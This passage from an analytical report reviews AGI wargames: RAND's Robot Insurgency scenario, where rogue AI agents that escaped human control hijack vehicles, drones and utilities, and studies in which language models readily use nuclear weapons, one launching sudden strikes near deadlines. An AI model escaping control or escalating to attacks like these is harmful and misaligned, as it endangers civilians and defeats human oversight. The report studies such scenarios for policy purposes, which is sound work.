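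The timing makes the loss of safety research worse. Companies in these games usually neglect safety until they are close to the most advanced AI, then rush to catch up. An attack in the final stage interrupts that work. Even a team that obtains another's safety research may not have time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for.

The rules also penalize deployment by more than one team, because each team rolls separately for whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any AI is unsafe. If the American and Chinese AIs each have a 70 percent chance of being safe and both teams deploy, the chance that both AIs are safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. If a war cuts each AI's chance to 50 percent and both teams still deploy, the chance that both are safe drops to 25 percent.

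This arithmetic can also favor an attacker. If a strike stops the rival from deploying, only one AI has to be safe. The chance that the attacker's AI is safe could then fall from 70 percent to 50 percent without leaving the world worse off than if both sides had deployed in peace. So if conflict never helped, either attacks rarely kept a rival from deploying or the fighting severely damaged the survivors' safety work. The facilitators don't say which. They also decided how much damage each war did, so their finding partly reflects their rulings.

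There are other reasons to be cautious about the word "never". The games that ended in war were presumably already the most hostile, and some would have ended badly without any fighting. The facilitators don't compare similar games with and without a war. Sessions also end soon after a late attack, so if destroying data centers delayed AI by two years, the players had no chance to spend those years on safety. The incentive to hurry may also have mattered less than it seems. No team ever postponed deployment over safety, even in peacetime, so war could only hurry teams that weren't yet ready to deploy.

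Who decided on deployment after an attack also depended on the country. American companies that partnered with their government in these games often kept the final say over deployment, while the government controlled the armed forces that protected them. After a strike, a company could therefore deploy its AI while the president was still trying to arrange a ceasefire. Chinese teams had usually brought their companies under state control, so the same players could decide on both deployment and a ceasefire.

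### How RAND's participants answered an attack on Los Angeles

In Robot Insurgency, the RAND scenario that opens with 26 deaths in Los Angeles, participants had to recommend a response before they knew who had attacked them. The attackers had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Services had failed across the country, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world.

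Smith and colleagues found that the response participants preferred depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt China's next move around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI that had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread.

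Participants thought the United States would have to choose between mobilizing against China around Taiwan and asking for China's close cooperation. The second briefing, set one week later, blamed rogue AI agents. A president who had mobilized in the first week would have spent it confronting the government whose help the United States now needed. Participants did not face that consequence because RAND's second briefing was fixed.

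Regardless of who was to blame, participants wanted to isolate suspect data centers, strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and prepare to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, so China would have faced American warnings even if it was not responsible.

Participants in all four runs wanted to counterattack once they knew about the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Of the documented exercises, this one comes closest to a victim proposing to retaliate against computers. But much of the hardware would have belonged to the United States or to other victim countries, so the proposals had little to do with punishing a rival.

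The attack killed civilians and shut down public services. Participants might have reacted less strongly if it had destroyed a data center and killed nobody.

### Expecting restraint, or hoping to stay hidden

RAND's participants said that uncertainty about what other attacks might come in the next few days would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if those measures were themselves disruptive. A single limited strike creates the same uncertainty, because the victim can't tell whether more attacks will follow. An attacker who expects a limited reply to such a strike may therefore be wrong.

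This is a problem for the gradual escalation that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose. If real officials think like RAND's participants, they could respond to hints of a worse step by hitting back hard before it comes, instead of backing down. An attacker could try to reassure the victim that nothing more is coming, but that would remove the pressure to back down.

The attacked side may also retaliate somewhere unexpected. When RAND's participants considered how to respond to a Chinese cyberattack, they looked beyond cyber retaliation and thought about Taiwan, because they feared that the attack was preparation for something larger. A player who expects retaliation for a strike on a data center to be limited to data centers is therefore likely to underestimate R, the harm from retaliation in the expected-value test.

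Secrecy gives an attacker only limited protection. China was innocent in RAND's scenario, but participants still discussed military action against it in case it was guilty. A covert attack by a third country could therefore start a war between the United States and China that the attacker might not want. Participants in every run wanted a better way to trace AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also wanted to set up a private channel to Beijing before any crisis over rogue AI. A government under false suspicion could use such a channel to make its case.

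In the cyber wargames that The Republic of Agora republished, by contrast, doubt about the attacker's identity slowed players down. The two findings can both be right, because doubt about who attacked makes a government hesitate, while fear of another attack makes it want to act. Hiding is worthwhile for the attacker only if the hesitation is stronger. If secrecy reduces the chance of retaliation to 60 percent of what it would be after an open attack, but a frightened victim hits twice as hard, the expected retaliation is 20 percent greater (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). This reasoning applies only to sabotage.

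An attack meant to slow a rival's AI might also lead the rival to adopt AI faster. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it rapidly. They meant defensive tools rather than AGI. But the same companies would probably build both in the same data centers, and a government that has just been attacked may not distinguish carefully between them.

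### Why games between language models can't fill the gap

Researchers have much more data on how language models retaliate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear superpowers through 21 crises, 329 turns in all. The crises involved issues such as alliances, scarce resources, fear of a first strike and regime survival. In each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

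The models in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) retaliated readily, de-escalating only a quarter of the time after an opponent used tactical nuclear weapons. At least one model used such weapons in almost every game, and none ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was mostly passive and lost every game without a deadline, but it won three quarters of the games with one, sometimes by launching a sudden nuclear attack near the end.

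None of this shows how people would respond to an attack on compute. The crises were not about AI projects, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models rather than about human behavior. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others, while officials' private doubts rarely appear in the data.

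Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that supports this caution. In it, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis between the United States and China.

### The second exchange, repairs and allies

In the published games, an attack comes near the end and the session stops soon afterwards, so they don't show how the first attacker responds to retaliation. Real conflicts rarely end with retaliation. The first attacker has to decide whether to strike again, offer terms or give up, and that choice may matter more than the original attack. RAND's two-turn format can't show this choice either.

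In July 2026 the think tank CSIS ran an exercise that wasn't about AGI. American lawmakers defended against cyberattacks by an AI agent that played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the agent first disrupted the contractors that move military supplies. By the third move, the Americans were still busy defending a wide range of systems, and the agent switched to software they had left undefended, corrupting the data that planners use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. An exercise that stopped after one exchange would have missed this change. The agent's choices are not good evidence of how Chinese officers would adapt.

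Repairs are also missing, because no published AGI game has continued long enough for players to make decisions about them. After a strike, the victim has to choose between spending on new data centers and spending on weapons. A team that expects a second strike might not rebuild at all, or might rebuild in an allied country. The attacker has to watch the repairs and decide whether to interrupt them. Ukraine faced that decision at the Kremniy El chip plant and attacked it again within four months.

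These games rarely include allies as players. Intelligence Rising usually has no team for Europe or Japan, though an attacker might depend on both for chipmaking supplies. The AI Futures Project's games can include a European player, but the account of the missile strikes doesn't mention how Europe responded. RAND has used its format with European policymakers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as cabinet ministers. Their crisis involved the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, so they didn't have to decide whether to support an ally whose data centers had been attacked, or one that had bombed another country's data centers.

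CNAS (2026) has recommended that American policymakers run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That would make the United States the attacker, which is rare in the public record. The exercise could teach them about retaliation only if the Chinese team were free to choose its own reply and the American side had enough turns afterwards to deal with it.
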